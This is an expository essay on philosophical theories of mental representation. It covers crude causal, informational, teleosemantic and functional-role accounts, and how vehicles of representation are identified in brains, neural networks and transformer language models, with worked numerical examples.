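# What makes an internal state a representation: teleosemantic and functional-role theories

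## What a theory of representation has to explain

A mental representation is an internal state that stands for something, usually something outside the system that has the state. Psychologists and neuroscientists explain behaviour by describing such states and what the system does with them, and many AI researchers explain their programs the same way. For example, a pedestrian steps back from the kerb because a state of her brain represents an approaching cab. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, traces the idea to Aristotle, who compared perception to wax taking the imprint of a signet ring. The modern debate usually starts from Franz Brentano, an Austrian psychologist who in 1874 proposed "direction toward an object" as the defining feature of the mental.

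No one has settled how a brain state can be about a cab in the street. Artiga and Martínez (2025), in their *Editors' introduction* to an issue of the journal *Theoria*, observe that cognitive science and AI treat representation as foundational but are nowhere near a consensus on what the word refers to. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, gave neuroscientists and psychologists short descriptions of brain activity and found them generally unsure whether to call it a representation. They concluded that the brain sciences should reform the concept or drop it. Richmond (2023), in a commentary on the study, calls the experiments revealing but thinks the conclusion rests on an implausible assumption about how scientific concepts work.

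### Vehicle and content

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, introduces mental representations with the example of the words "roses are red" printed on a page. The ink marks are the vehicle, a physical thing with a shape and a position. The content is what the sentence says about flowers and their colour. On Shea's view, mental representations are likewise physical things with meaning. The vehicle and the content need not share properties. Black ink can carry a content about redness, and a French sentence can carry the same content in different marks. Content also determines when a representation is correct, so the sentence is true if roses are red and false otherwise.

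Place cells, which are neurons in the hippocampus, are a well-studied counterpart in neuroscience. *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance* describes each cell as firing most when a rat's head is in one particular patch of its surroundings, whichever way the rat faces, and staying almost silent elsewhere. The firing is the vehicle, and the content is usually taken to be the rat's location. Cells for neighbouring places need not be next to each other in the hippocampus, so they are not laid out like a map of the rat's surroundings.

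In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) used light to switch on a small number of place cells in mice doing a spatial memory task in virtual reality. The stimulation biased where the animals carried out the task, which is good evidence that the firing helps steer behaviour. The claim that it does so *by representing a place* goes further, and we need a theory of representation to say what would make that claim true.

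Artificial neural networks raise the same issue. Such a network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function: *a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*), where the *x*s are the incoming numbers, the *w*s are the weights and *b* is the constant, which training also adjusts. The result *a* is the unit's activation. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Training typically starts from random weights. A program runs examples through the network, measures the error *E* (how far the output is from the desired one) and calculates how *E* would change if each weight rose slightly. Gradient descent then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, replacing *w* with *w* − *η* ∂*E*/∂*w*, where *η* sets the size of the step. The program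 repeats this many times. Usually nobody specifies what any given internal unit should respond to.

In a network that sorts images, the candidate vehicles include the activations of single units and directions in activation space, where each axis is the activation of one unit in a layer. Candidate contents include fur, curves and dog heads. Researchers often fail to distinguish vehicles from contents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay for people who study the insides of AI models, collects passages in which the word "feature" means a part of the network in one sentence and a property of the pictured animal in another. The question "Which features does this model have?" can therefore be about what the model represents or about where and how it does so, and these two questions need different methods.

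### Two questions

Given a vehicle, a theory has to explain what makes it a representation at all, which Martínez calls the representational status question. Many cognitive scientists count activity in the early visual areas of the brain as representational, but very few would say the same of a single ion channel or the colour of a neuron. A theory should give a principled reason for the difference. It should also address the many disputed cases, such as the alarm calls of vervet monkeys and the chemical signalling of bacteria.

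A theory must also explain why a state has one content rather than another. Place cells, for example, seem to represent places rather than days of the week, and something must make that so. Shea mentions two current disputes of this kind in psychology, over whether the mirror neuron system represents other agents' goals or only their patterns of movement, and over whether infants represent what other people believe or just keep track of behaviour. Researchers can agree on everything a cell responds to and causes, and still disagree about what it represents.

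Many philosophers treat the two questions as fairly independent. Shea answers them together, with one set of conditions that both makes a state a representation and fixes its content. Answering the content question alone is risky because a rule for assigning contents can easily assign them to things that represent nothing. If correlation were enough for content, smoke would represent fire in the same sense that a thought does.

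Both questions concern what makes it the case that a state represents something, not how an investigator can find out that it does. A brain recording may be excellent evidence that a state represents an edge in the visual field, but the theory still has to explain what representing the edge consists in.

### The crude causal theory

An old answer was that a picture represents what it resembles. Dennis Stampe objected in 1977 that a photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin Trudy, but is a photograph of Judy because she, not Trudy, was involved in producing it (*Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Resemblance also runs both ways, so a sitter resembles her portrait as much as it resembles her, but she does not represent the portrait.

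According to the crude causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. More exactly, a state of type *R* represents that an *F* is present if and only if every occurrence of *R* is caused by the presence of an *F*. Martínez remarks that no one has ever endorsed his version of the theory, but the way it fails has shaped most later work.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes Joan, who has a type of belief state that cats usually cause. One day a small fox causes it. We would naturally say that Joan has mistaken a fox for a cat. On the crude causal theory, though, her state could mean *cat* only if cats caused it every time. Since its causes include a small fox, it must mean *cat or small fox*, and Joan is right that the animal in front of her is one of those. If a blow to the head triggered the same state, the content would widen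 to include that too, and the same goes for any other cause, so on this theory the state can never be mistaken.

In *Semantics, Wisconsin style*, Jerry Fodor (1984) gave this difficulty its best-known form, the disjunction problem, which is named for the "or" in the unwanted content.

An obvious repair is to say that a state represents only what reliably causes it, but Robert Cummins raises two objections in the chapter *Covariance II*. First, if we describe the fox's distance, angle and lighting in enough detail, we reach a situation in which the fox would reliably trigger the state. Second, some errors are systematic. A person who always mistakes shrews for mice is wrong every time, even though shrews reliably cause her "mouse" state.

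Another repair is to count only what causes the state in good conditions, when nobody would confuse a fox with a cat. But which conditions are good depends on what is being represented. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, points out that recognising a tuba may take good light, while recognising a star takes darkness. So we seem to need to know a state's content before we can choose the right conditions for it, but the theory was supposed to supply that content.

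Fodor later made a more ingenious proposal, that a state's content is the cause on which its other causes depend. Foxes trigger Joan's state only because they look like cats, so if cats did not trigger it, foxes would not either. But Joan could learn to tell foxes from cats, and cats would still trigger the state. Cummins answers with the story of Broomhilda, whose tribe needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare that she has never seen one, and she trains by catching shrews. Cummins argues that her state is about mice, even though it would have no link to mice without its link to shrews. Fodor responds that only her present dispositions count, however she acquired them. Cummins finds this ad hoc. He also objects that the proposal works only if we imagine the two links breaking in different ways, though he admits he has no conclusive argument on this point. The exchange does not refute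 Fodor's theory, but it leaves the theory's explanatory value in doubt.

### The demand for misrepresentation

A representation must be able to be wrong, partly because we explain success by correct representation and failure by incorrect representation. For example, a man misses his train because he thought it was not yet eight o'clock. In Shea's neural example, a rat sets off in the wrong direction and never reaches the food because its hippocampal cells misrepresent where it is. If the cells could not misrepresent the rat's location, describing their content would add little to a list of their causes.

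The rat also shows why the demand is hard to meet. Whether its cells are correct depends on where the rat is, but its location seems to make no difference to how one neuron's firing triggers another's. A theory must identify facts that could plausibly set a standard of correctness that depends on the world outside the animal.

A representation's target is the thing it is aimed at, and its content is what it represents that thing as. If you glimpse crumpled paper blowing down a street and take it for a cat, an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleological theories distinguishes your inner state, its target (the paper) and its content (*cat*). Misrepresentation is a mismatch between target and content. On the crude causal theory, no mismatch can arise because the content is derived from whatever the target happens to be.

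Besides allowing for error, a theory of representation has to explain why a state represents one thing rather than another. When Joan correctly sees a cat, the pattern of light on her retina and activity in earlier visual areas also help cause her state. Because these are present along with the cat even when she is right, excluding cases of error does not settle which one her state represents. The cat is also an animal and a furry object. A theory that leaves open which of these the state represents suffers from indeterminacy. A theory also has to explain how people can think about tree spirits, which presumably have never caused anything.

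### Function and role

One family of answers starts from biological function. Hearts both pump blood and make thumping noises, but their function is to pump, even though doctors find the noise useful. A heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning. Teleosemantics applies this idea to representation by holding that a state's content depends on its function, or on the functions of the mechanisms that produce or use it. Most versions define a function as an effect for which past selection favoured things of that type. When a fox triggers Joan's state, the state's function doesn't change, so its content can still be *cat* and Joan can be wrong. Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* gave the approach its first full statement in 1984, and David Papineau developed his own version in the same decade.

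The other family, functional-role semantics, explains a state's content by the role it plays among other states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* gives the example of "bachelor", which would get its meaning partly from its inferential connection to "unmarried". Fodor accepted a theory of this kind in the 1960s and early 1970s but later argued against all of them. On such a theory, Joan's state would get its content from leading her to expect purring and to infer that the animal is somebody's pet, a role it keeps when a fox triggers it. But if a thought about dogs gets its content from images of dogs and the remembered sound of barking, Shea asks, where do the images get theirs? Some versions address this by including a state's links to perception and action in its role.

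### What "naturalistic" requires

Theorists in both families usually want their account to be naturalistic. Fodor gave the standard formulation of this requirement, which Cummins quotes: we want a statement of the form "*R* represents *S*" is true if *C*, where the condition *C* contains no terms such as "means", "refers to" or "believes". *C* may include causes, probabilities and histories of selection, but not prior meanings.

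A theory of representation also cannot rely on an interpreter to give internal states their content. The sign "%" means *percent* because people agreed that it does, and a column of alcohol indicates the temperature to someone who reads the thermometer. This meaning is derived, because it comes from the users' thoughts. Ryder argues that if brain states got their content this way, each would need an interpreter whose own states needed interpreting, and so on forever. Some states must therefore have underived content. Tree rings provide a contrast, because a forester can read a tree's age from them but nothing in the tree does.

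A theory must do more than avoid semantic terms, which Cummins shows is easy. A theorist can pick an occasion on which a cat did cause a "cat" state, call the responsible mechanism *M*, and define the right conditions as those in which *M* operates as it did then. This definition mentions no meanings, but it explains nothing about representation.

Some philosophers doubt that there is anything here to explain. According to Mace and Roskies in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Frances Egan's *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) accepts that vehicles are real but denies that a substantive relation connects them to their contents, and takes a pragmatic view of content instead. If Egan is right, the search for *C* is a mistake. Shea accepts that there may be no naturalistic account, but he sees no compelling argument that rules one out in advance and thinks the only fair test is to try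 to build one.

### From a candidate state to a content

Suppose a researcher claims that a certain pattern of firing, or a certain direction in a network's activation space, represents cats. We first have to identify the vehicle, the exact state in question, because otherwise we cannot say when it occurs. We can then ask how it relates to the world, for example whether it occurs more often when cats are around or belongs to a set of states whose relations mirror relations among animals. We also need to know its role, because a state may correlate with cats without affecting anything the system does. A relation to cats and a role in behaviour do not yet give the state a standard of correctness, so we need to establish whether it has a function and, if so, which of its relations and effects that function involves. Only then can we assign a content, which should be specific enough to tell us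 which occasions would count as mistakes. Finally, we test the assignment, for instance by changing the state and seeing whether the system goes wrong in the way we would expect if the state had that content.

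## Picking out the candidate vehicle

A state that represents cats must be able to occur more than once, because an occurrence can be a mistake only if it belongs to a type that has a content. But no brain state ever recurs exactly. A neuron might fire 41 times in one second and 43 times in the next, with different gaps between the spikes, and the activity of neighbouring neurons changes too. So before we can ask what a state represents, we have to decide which differences two occurrences can have and still count as the same vehicle.

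### Alike for the system

The philosophers Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo, in *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, say that the properties that count are those to which the system is sensitive. Physical likeness does not settle whether two occurrences are the same vehicle, because any two are alike in some respects and unlike in others. On a paper map, the printed shapes and colours count, but the type of paper does not. In a brain, firing rates probably count, but the smell of the neurons does not. Suppose a computer chip's circuits treat anything below 0.8 volts as a 0 and anything above 2 volts as a 1. Then 2.1 and 4.9 volts are the same vehicle, while 0.7 and 2.1 volts are different vehicles, despite being only half as far apart.

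Under Shea's general criterion, two occurrences are instances of the same representation when their non-semantic properties ensure that the system processes them in the same way. Non-semantic properties are those we can describe without saying what anything means, such as voltage, firing rate or timing. The restriction to these properties matters because a neuron's response depends on the spikes that reach it, not on what they represent.

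The criterion can also separate states that are physically the same. The letters "barn" mean a farm building in English and a child in Swedish, because speakers of the two languages process them differently. Shea suggests that one pattern of firing may similarly represent a location or an episode from the animal's past, depending on how the brain's connections are set up. He would say that this one vehicle falls under two "syntactic types". In his earlier work he called the type itself the vehicle, which is simpler for deciding whether two states count as the same.

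If the types are real features of the system, they help to explain things that a summary of its behaviour would not. Shea imagines a visual mechanism that first represents the colour and motion of small patches, and then combines these to represent whole moving surfaces. A mistake about a patch will probably cause a mistake about the surface, but if signals only run forwards, a mistake that arises at the second stage won't affect the first. If contents were just a convenient way of describing what the animal does, we would have no particular reason to expect this pattern, or to expect animals and people to learn about new places one at a time without everything else they represent changing too.

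How states are sorted into types of vehicle depends partly on the system's surroundings. On Shea's view, a state is a vehicle only if it helps the system perform some function in its environment, so states that count as one type of vehicle for one task may count as several for another. Within a given system, though, all instances of a type share the physical properties that determine how the system processes them.

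### Format

Two systems can represent the same thing in different ways, as a street map and a page of directions do. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo explain this difference in format by the transformations that the vehicles can undergo. What they call inner constraints limit the values a vehicle can take, while outer constraints limit its values according to the values of other vehicles. In their analogy, an action figure's arm may move freely or click between a few fixed positions (an inner constraint), and moving one leg may also move the other (an outer constraint). A format is the whole set of these constraints, which determines what computations the system can carry out.

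Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo describe the format of place-cell activity without mentioning places. Each cell's firing rates fall into classes, and later cells respond the same way to any rate within a class. Activity in one cell also makes activity in certain others more or less likely. This format suits navigation, since cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, but it would suit any task that involves points in a space of relations. There is some evidence that the brain uses the same system for "distances" between abstract concepts. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo therefore think it misleading to call the format map-like.

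Format can explain why a system is good at a task. Female baboons keep track of a hierarchy of families and of ranks within each family. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp suggests that they represent this hierarchy in something like a tree diagram. If one animal moves in a tree, all her relations to the others change at once, whereas a list of sentences ("X outranks Y", "X outranks Z") would need many separate corrections. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo accept such comparisons as a way of generating hypotheses, but they don't think that internal formats must resemble public ones such as diagrams and sentences. *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation*, by Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, gives an example of the comparison going wrong. In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain how thoughts combine, because this required a language-like format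 that networks mostly lacked. Later networks came close to combining representations in this way without explicit symbols or rules.

Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model*, takes a similar approach, borrowed from computer science. He distinguishes formats by the operations they allow and by what stays the same under those operations. Adding "cat" to a list that already contains it makes the list longer, but adding it to a set that already contains it changes nothing. You can sort a list, but sorting a set makes no sense. Klein also points out that a drawing of a graph (a collection of points joined by lines) can carry the same information as a graph in a computer's memory without supporting the same operations. So a system can represent something with a complex structure in a format that lacks that structure.

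### Units, patterns and regions

The simplest candidate for a vehicle is the activity of a single cell or unit. For instance, neuroscientists have found a neuron that responds to Jennifer Aniston's face. Even in a single cell, the vehicle might be each spike, a sequence of spikes or the firing rate, as Mace points out in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*.

Researchers focus on single units in artificial networks partly because of how they set up the output layer. In NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text, the designers chose output units to stand for properties of speech sounds, such as where in the mouth a speaker makes them. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, notes that researchers commonly interpret hidden units, the ones between input and output, in the same way. They look for what the inputs that activate a unit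 have in common. But nobody assigned meanings to the hidden units, and what the inputs share is often a long and unnatural "this or that or the other". Two networks that learn the same task also rarely end up with units that respond to the same things.

The next candidate is the pattern of activation across a whole layer. Each pattern is a point in activation space, but single points are too specific to be vehicles because the same point seldom recurs. Shea proposed in 2003 that the vehicles are clusters of points, which are regions of activation space. When researchers grouped nearby activation patterns in NETtalk's hidden layer, they found that the layer separated vowels from consonants on the way to the output.

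Shea sets four conditions for a good way of sorting a network's states. It should ignore the details of particular weights and patterns, but still capture the mechanism the network uses to do its task. It should also apply to other networks trained on the same task, and help explain how a network gets new examples right. He argues that sorting states by cluster meets all four conditions. A new input can produce a pattern that lands in an existing cluster, and the later layers then treat it much as they treated earlier members.

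A vehicle can also extend over time rather than being a momentary pattern. In a later book, Shea imagines a walking animal in which each leg moves in a cycle controlled partly by the brain and partly by the leg's own weight. The time lag between the two cycles could be a vehicle for the instruction to speed up or slow down.

### Directions

A direction in activation space is a weighted combination of units. Suppose two hidden units respond to four nouns as follows. The last two columns give the totals, before adding any constant, that two possible later units would receive, one with incoming weights of 1 and −1 and the other with weights of 1 and 1.

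| Noun | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Total with weights (1, −1) | Total with weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First singular | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Second singular | 2 | 3 | −1 | 5 |
| First plural | 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Second plural | 3 | 2 | +1 | 5 |

Neither hidden unit separates singular from plural on its own. Unit 1 gives 0 and 2 for the singular nouns and 1 and 3 for the plurals, so any threshold puts at least one noun on the wrong side. Unit 2 has the same problem. The direction (1, −1) separates them, because subtracting the second activation from the first gives −1 for both singulars and +1 for both plurals. If a later unit has these weights, outputs zero for negative totals and passes positive totals on unchanged, it will output 0 for singular nouns and 1 for plural ones.

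A later unit with weights (1, 1) cannot do this. It receives 1 and 5 from the singular nouns and the same two values from the plurals. If it is the only unit that receives input from this layer, the distinction between singular and plural is lost to the rest of the network, even though anyone who inspects the two hidden units can still see it.

In general, a unit with weights **w** responds identically to two patterns **a** and **a**′ if **w** · (**a** − **a**′) = 0, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For (0, 1) and (2, 3), the difference is (−2, −2), so a unit with weights (1, −1) responds identically to both. For (0, 1) and (1, 0), the difference is (−1, 1), so a unit with weights (1, 1) responds identically to both. What counts as a vehicle therefore depends on which unit receives it. A network with both later units would sort the same four patterns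 in two ways at once, grouping (0, 1) with (2, 3) for the first unit and with (1, 0) for the second.

The example also shows a limit of sorting by nearness. The first singular noun is about 1.4 from the first plural but about 2.8 from the other singular, so a cluster analysis would pair each singular noun with a plural one. Patterns that are far apart can have exactly the same effect, and Shea recognised that distant points in one layer may end up close together in the next. Nearby patterns tend to have similar effects, since for given weights a small difference in the input can make only a limited difference to the total. Clusters are therefore a reasonable first guess, but we have to check them against the weights.

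The reader may consist of several units. For example, two later units might pass on the two activations separately, and a third, further on, might subtract one from the other. So we have to consider everything the rest of the network does with the layer.

### Distances, and several formats at once

Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that a language model contains several kinds of vehicle and several formats. He focuses on transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into words or pieces of words, called tokens, and turns each into a list of numbers, or vector. A series of layers then updates these vectors. Mallory thinks that directions in the space of these vectors and distances between the vectors both carry content.

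The distances matter because of an operation called attention. For each token *i*, a part of the network called an attention head multiplies the token's vector by one set of weights to get a "query" **q**ᵢ. It multiplies the vector of each token *j* by another set of weights to get a "key" **k**ⱼ, and then calculates a score:

*s*ᵢⱼ = **q**ᵢ · **k**ⱼ / √*d*

Here *d* is the number of entries in each query or key. The head converts the scores into proportions that add up to 1, which determine how much information token *i* takes from each token *j*. For example, in "the keys to the cabinet", a high score between "cabinet" and "keys" could move the information that the next verb should be plural from "keys" to "cabinet". If the queries and keys have fixed lengths, a higher score means the query and key are closer together. The score depends on both vectors, so the head's output depends on a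 relation between two activations.

Mallory contrasts this with a recurrent network, an older design that takes in words one at a time and compresses them into a single vector. The vectors for two words may still be near each other or far apart, but the network has no operation that compares them. In his view, attention makes language models more powerful because it lets them use information that was only implicit in the relations between vectors.

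He distinguishes three formats on this basis. Some vehicles are mere labels, such as the arbitrary numbers that some systems assign to tokens, where 501 need not be closer in meaning to 502 than to 9,000. In an analogue format, differences between the vehicles mirror differences between the things they represent. A representation is structural only if the system also computes with the relations between its vehicles. More generally, Mallory points out that a medium can vary in ways that the operations on it are not sensitive to. The two hidden units above can vary in two dimensions, but a later unit with weights (1, −1) is sensitive to only one, the difference between their activations.

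Klein, by contrast, argues that the formats in transformers support at best an ordered sequence, like a list, while human language needs more structured formats. He restricts the argument to very simple models and takes his examples from OpenAI's first GPT, so it is weak evidence about today's systems. It is also compatible with Mallory's main claim, because a network could use several formats that are all simple. In *Intro to the Symposium*, Sprevak and Fallon interpret Mallory as denying that the vehicles are any one part of the architecture, whether single neurons, patterns of activation or regions of activation space. The examples above support him. Whether a unit, a direction or a distance is a vehicle depends on the operations the network applies to it, and a transformer applies several.

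### Weights

A network's weights are also candidate vehicles, and Mallory distinguishes the content stored in them from the content of the activations that pass through the network. Klein explains that a transformer's activations can represent something about the present task because they change with the text. The weights are fixed, so if they represent anything, he says, it must be something general that the network learned from its training data. For example, an activation might represent that a particular noun is plural, while a set of weights might represent that plural nouns take plural verbs.

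Whether weights represent anything is a harder question. In the two-unit example, the weights (1, −1) explain why the difference between the hidden units matters to the rest of the network. This explanation doesn't require the weights to have content of their own, just as we can describe how a lock responds to keys without supposing that it represents them. Particular weights also fit Shea's conditions poorly, because two networks that start from different random weights can learn the same task and end up with weights that have no obvious similarity. This counts against treating one exact set of weights as the vehicle, but some more abstract property of the weights might still be one.

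Neuroscientists face a similar choice about memory. In *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, Mace describes competing models of the engram, the lasting trace that an experience leaves in the brain. Some locate it in molecules inside cells, others in synapses (the connections between neurons, which resemble a network's weights), and others in groups of neurons. She argues that it is still unclear which of these does the representing.

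### How the sorting goes wrong

A researcher can easily choose a vehicle because it is convenient to measure. In some experiments, neuroscientists genetically modify animals so that active neurons glow green, and treat the glowing cells as a unit. Mace asks whether the vehicle is the arrangement of these cells, their connections to one another, or their connections to later areas. She worries that the patterns researchers can detect may not be the ones the brain uses.

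Researchers also have to simplify their recordings to find the same pattern twice, for example by smoothing a sequence of spikes or averaging over many neurons. This can remove the difference that matters. If we averaged the two hidden units in the example, we would get 0.5 and 2.5 for the singular nouns and the same for the plurals. We might then conclude that the layer had no information about number, even if a later unit subtracted one activation from the other and used the result. The opposite mistake is to find the direction (1, −1) ourselves and assume that the network uses it, when the only later unit has weights (1, 1).

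Mace thinks these problems are serious enough to favour a pragmatic view of vehicles over a realist one. She also says they concern the limits of our knowledge, and her argument against realism seems too quick to me. There may be a fact about which differences a later brain area responds to even if nobody can yet measure it. These limits are much less severe in an artificial network, where we can record every activation and inspect every weight, but we still have to work out which of many overlapping patterns matter.

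Another mistake is to decide on the content first and then look for a vehicle to match. Someone convinced that a layer represents grammatical number will probably find a direction that separates singular from plural nouns. In a layer of 1,000 units, some direction and threshold will split almost any set of 1,000 patterns into any two groups, even random ones. A direction that works only on the nouns used to find it is therefore very weak evidence that the layer represents number. Even one that also works on new nouns might have no effect on the rest of the network.

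Starting with the content can also make two vehicles look like one. Suppose one pair of units carries a noun's grammatical number to the part of a network that chooses verbs, and a separate pair carries it to the part that chooses pronouns. If we call both pairs "the network's representation of number", we won't expect a fault in the first pair to produce wrong verbs alongside correct pronouns.

In practice, nobody can identify vehicles without some idea of what they might represent. Shea began his 2003 account with the vehicles, but he admits that his case for clusters depends partly on how useful it is to assign contents to them. He concludes that theorists have to develop their accounts of vehicles and contents together. This need not be circular. A researcher may look for a direction because she suspects that the network tracks number, as long as she can then describe the direction and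 its effects on later units without mentioning number.

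## Finding the relation between the state and the world

Once we can say when a vehicle occurs, we can ask how its occurrences relate to the world. Theories of content mostly rely on two relations, information and structural correspondence. A single state can carry information about a single condition, as smoke carries information about fire. Structural correspondence holds between a set of states and a set of things, as between the marks on a map and the streets of a town.

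### Information, strict and weak

The American philosopher Fred Dretske proposed the best-known definition of information in 1981. As Dretske (1983) restates it in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if:

P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1

P(A | B) means the probability of A given B, and *k* is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given its reading, the tank cannot be empty. The connection must also be lawful. If your phone rang whenever a stranger's did, but only by coincidence, its ringing would carry no information about the stranger's call.

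Dretske has three reasons for insisting on certainty. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that an animal is brown and the information that it is a hare, each with a probability of 0.91, but not the information that it is a brown hare, which would have a probability of about 0.83 if the two were independent. Information could also be lost along a chain. If *C* makes *B* 0.91 probable and *B* makes *A* 0.91 probable, *C* may make *A* only about 0.83 probable, even though each step meets the threshold. Finally, any threshold below 1 seems arbitrary if information is supposed to give us knowledge. For example, if a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you don't know that the next ball drawn will be red.

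Very few real signals meet this requirement. Suppes called it a mistake in *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book. Dretske defends it by arguing that we may take some background facts, which he calls channel conditions, for granted. For example, a ringing doorbell carries the information that someone is at the door, provided that the wiring is sound. Scarantino replies in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* that even if we assume sound wiring, children sometimes press the button and run away. Such children are an ordinary part of the world the bell is supposed to inform us about, so it is hard to see why we may ignore them.

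The *k* in the definition is also awkward, because a naturalistic theory of representation can't start from what somebody knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version without *k*, in which a state indicates a condition if the condition holds and has probability 1 given the state, assuming the channel conditions.

Scarantino's own definition is much weaker. A signal carries information about a condition if it changes the condition's probability, up or down, relative to some background data *d*, which nobody has to know:

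P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *d*) ≠ P(*s* is *F* | *d*)

### A prey detector

Imagine a neuron in an animal that hunts insects. Prey is present 20 percent of the time. The neuron fires in 90 percent of the moments when prey is present and in 10 percent of the others. In 1,000 moments, we would expect:

| | Prey | No prey | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Neuron silent | 20 | 720 | 740 |
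| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Prey is present in 180 of the 260 moments when the neuron fires, so firing raises the probability of prey from 0.20 to about 0.69. The neuron carries information about prey in the weak sense but not in the strict one. Its silence also carries information, because it lowers the probability of prey to about 0.03.

Scarantino distinguishes how much a signal changes a probability from how high the probability ends up. He measures the change with a logarithm, here log₂(0.69/0.20), or about 1.8 bits. If prey is present only 1 percent of the time and the neuron discriminates just as well, firing raises the probability of prey from 0.01 to about 0.08. This is a bigger change, about 3.1 bits, yet more than nine firings in ten are false alarms. So a state can carry a good deal of information about something that is usually absent when the state occurs.

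The weak definition also has a problem, because one fact can raise the probability of a second, and the second can raise the probability of a third, without the first raising the probability of the third. When we roll an ordinary die, learning that the result is 1 or 2 raises the probability that it is 2 or 3 from a third to a half. Learning that it is 2 or 3 raises the probability that it is 3 or 4 by the same amount. But if the result is 1 or 2, it can't be 3 or 4. So to show that a brain state carries information about prey, we have to check the whole connection between them. It isn't enough to show that the brain state carries information about the eye and that the eye carries information about prey.

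### Why information does not fix content

Suppose the neuron fires exactly when a small dark image moves across the animal's retina, and drifting leaves and seeds that cast the same image cause the 80 false alarms. The probability of such an image given a firing is then 1, so the neuron carries information about the image even in Dretske's strict sense, and its firing correlates more closely with the image than with prey. If a state represented whatever it correlates with most closely, the neuron would represent the image on the retina, and its firings at leaves and seeds would not be errors.

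The same firing also carries information that the animal's eyes are open, that there is some light, and that something small is nearby. If it usually makes the animal snap, it also carries information about the coming snap. Dretske accepts that a signal always carries many pieces of information, often nested in one another. For example, a signal that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle.

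We can't tell from the probabilities which cases a channel condition should leave out. If we make "no drifting leaves" a condition, we leave out the 80 false alarms and the probability of prey rises to 1. But leaving out the prey instead would make the firing strict information about leaves and seeds.

Neither Dretske's nor Scarantino's definition of information makes any firing a mistake. On Dretske's, a firing without prey doesn't carry the information that prey is present, because information cannot be false. On Scarantino's, all 260 firings raise the probability of prey to 0.69, whether or not an insect is there. Like resemblance, the relation also holds in both directions, since prey raises the probability of firing by a factor of about 3.5 and firing raises the probability of prey by the same factor. Dretske later added a function to his account, so that a state represents what it is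 supposed to indicate.

### Structural correspondence

Let *X* be a set of things in the world with some relation *R* among them, and *Y* a set of vehicles with some relation *S*. A mapping *f* from *X* to *Y* is a homomorphism if, whenever *x*₁ stands in *R* to *x*₂, *f*(*x*₁) stands in *S* to *f*(*x*₂). It is an isomorphism if it also pairs each thing with a different vehicle, leaves no vehicle unpaired, and *f*(*x*₁) stands in *S* to *f*(*x*₂) only when *x*₁ stands in *R* to *x*₂.

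Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, illustrates the difference between a homomorphism and an isomorphism with a thermometer whose column moves in one-centimetre steps, one per degree. Temperatures of 12.2 and 12.4 degrees both give a column of 12 cm, and 14 degrees gives 14 cm. A warmer temperature never gives a shorter column, so the mapping preserves order and is a homomorphism. It is not an isomorphism, because there are far more temperatures than the column's 101 possible heights. Maley thinks homomorphism is the right requirement, since requiring an isomorphism would exclude every instrument with limited resolution.

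*R* and *S* need not be the same relation. For example, the tendency of place cells to be active together can mirror nearness between places.

Theorists disagree about whether structural representation requires anything more than a mapping of this kind. Maley argues that analog representation, as in a thermometer, and structural representation, as in a map, are the same kind of representation, and that such examples differ only in their number of dimensions. A thermometer uses one magnitude to mirror another. A black-and-white photograph uses shades of grey to mirror brightness, and it also mirrors the horizontal and vertical positions of points. A map has more magnitudes than a thermometer and fewer than a photograph.

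Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, replied in 2026 that Maley is right about homomorphism but wrong to merge the two kinds. He had previously required an isomorphism, but now calls this strange because it would forbid a system from having two vehicles for the same thing. He still requires that in structural representation the system computes with the relations between its vehicles, and adding dimensions does not guarantee this. An analog code can be useful without such computations, because if similar vehicles stand for similar things, a little noise causes only a little error. Shea, in *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, makes much the same distinction. Firing rates that rise with the number of items in view are "organized", but that alone does not make them structural.

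Maley argues that we should separate a representation from the computations performed on it. A simple wind gauge and a wartime bombsight both represent wind speed by a magnitude, although the bombsight has thousands of moving parts that use it and the gauge has hardly any. This is a reasonable way to classify representations, but Maley says he is not explaining what makes something a representation. Mallory's extra condition matters more for that question because, unlike a photograph, which people can look at, a brain state can be used only by the rest of the brain.

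### Why correspondences are cheap

Maley shows that a homomorphism is easy to invent. We can assign 0 degrees to a height of 12 cm, 1 degree to 44 cm and 2 degrees to 5 cm, then define an order on heights in which 12 comes before 44 and 44 before 5. The mapping preserves order, but only because we invented the order to fit it. Maley therefore allows only natural relations among magnitudes, such as being taller or warmer.

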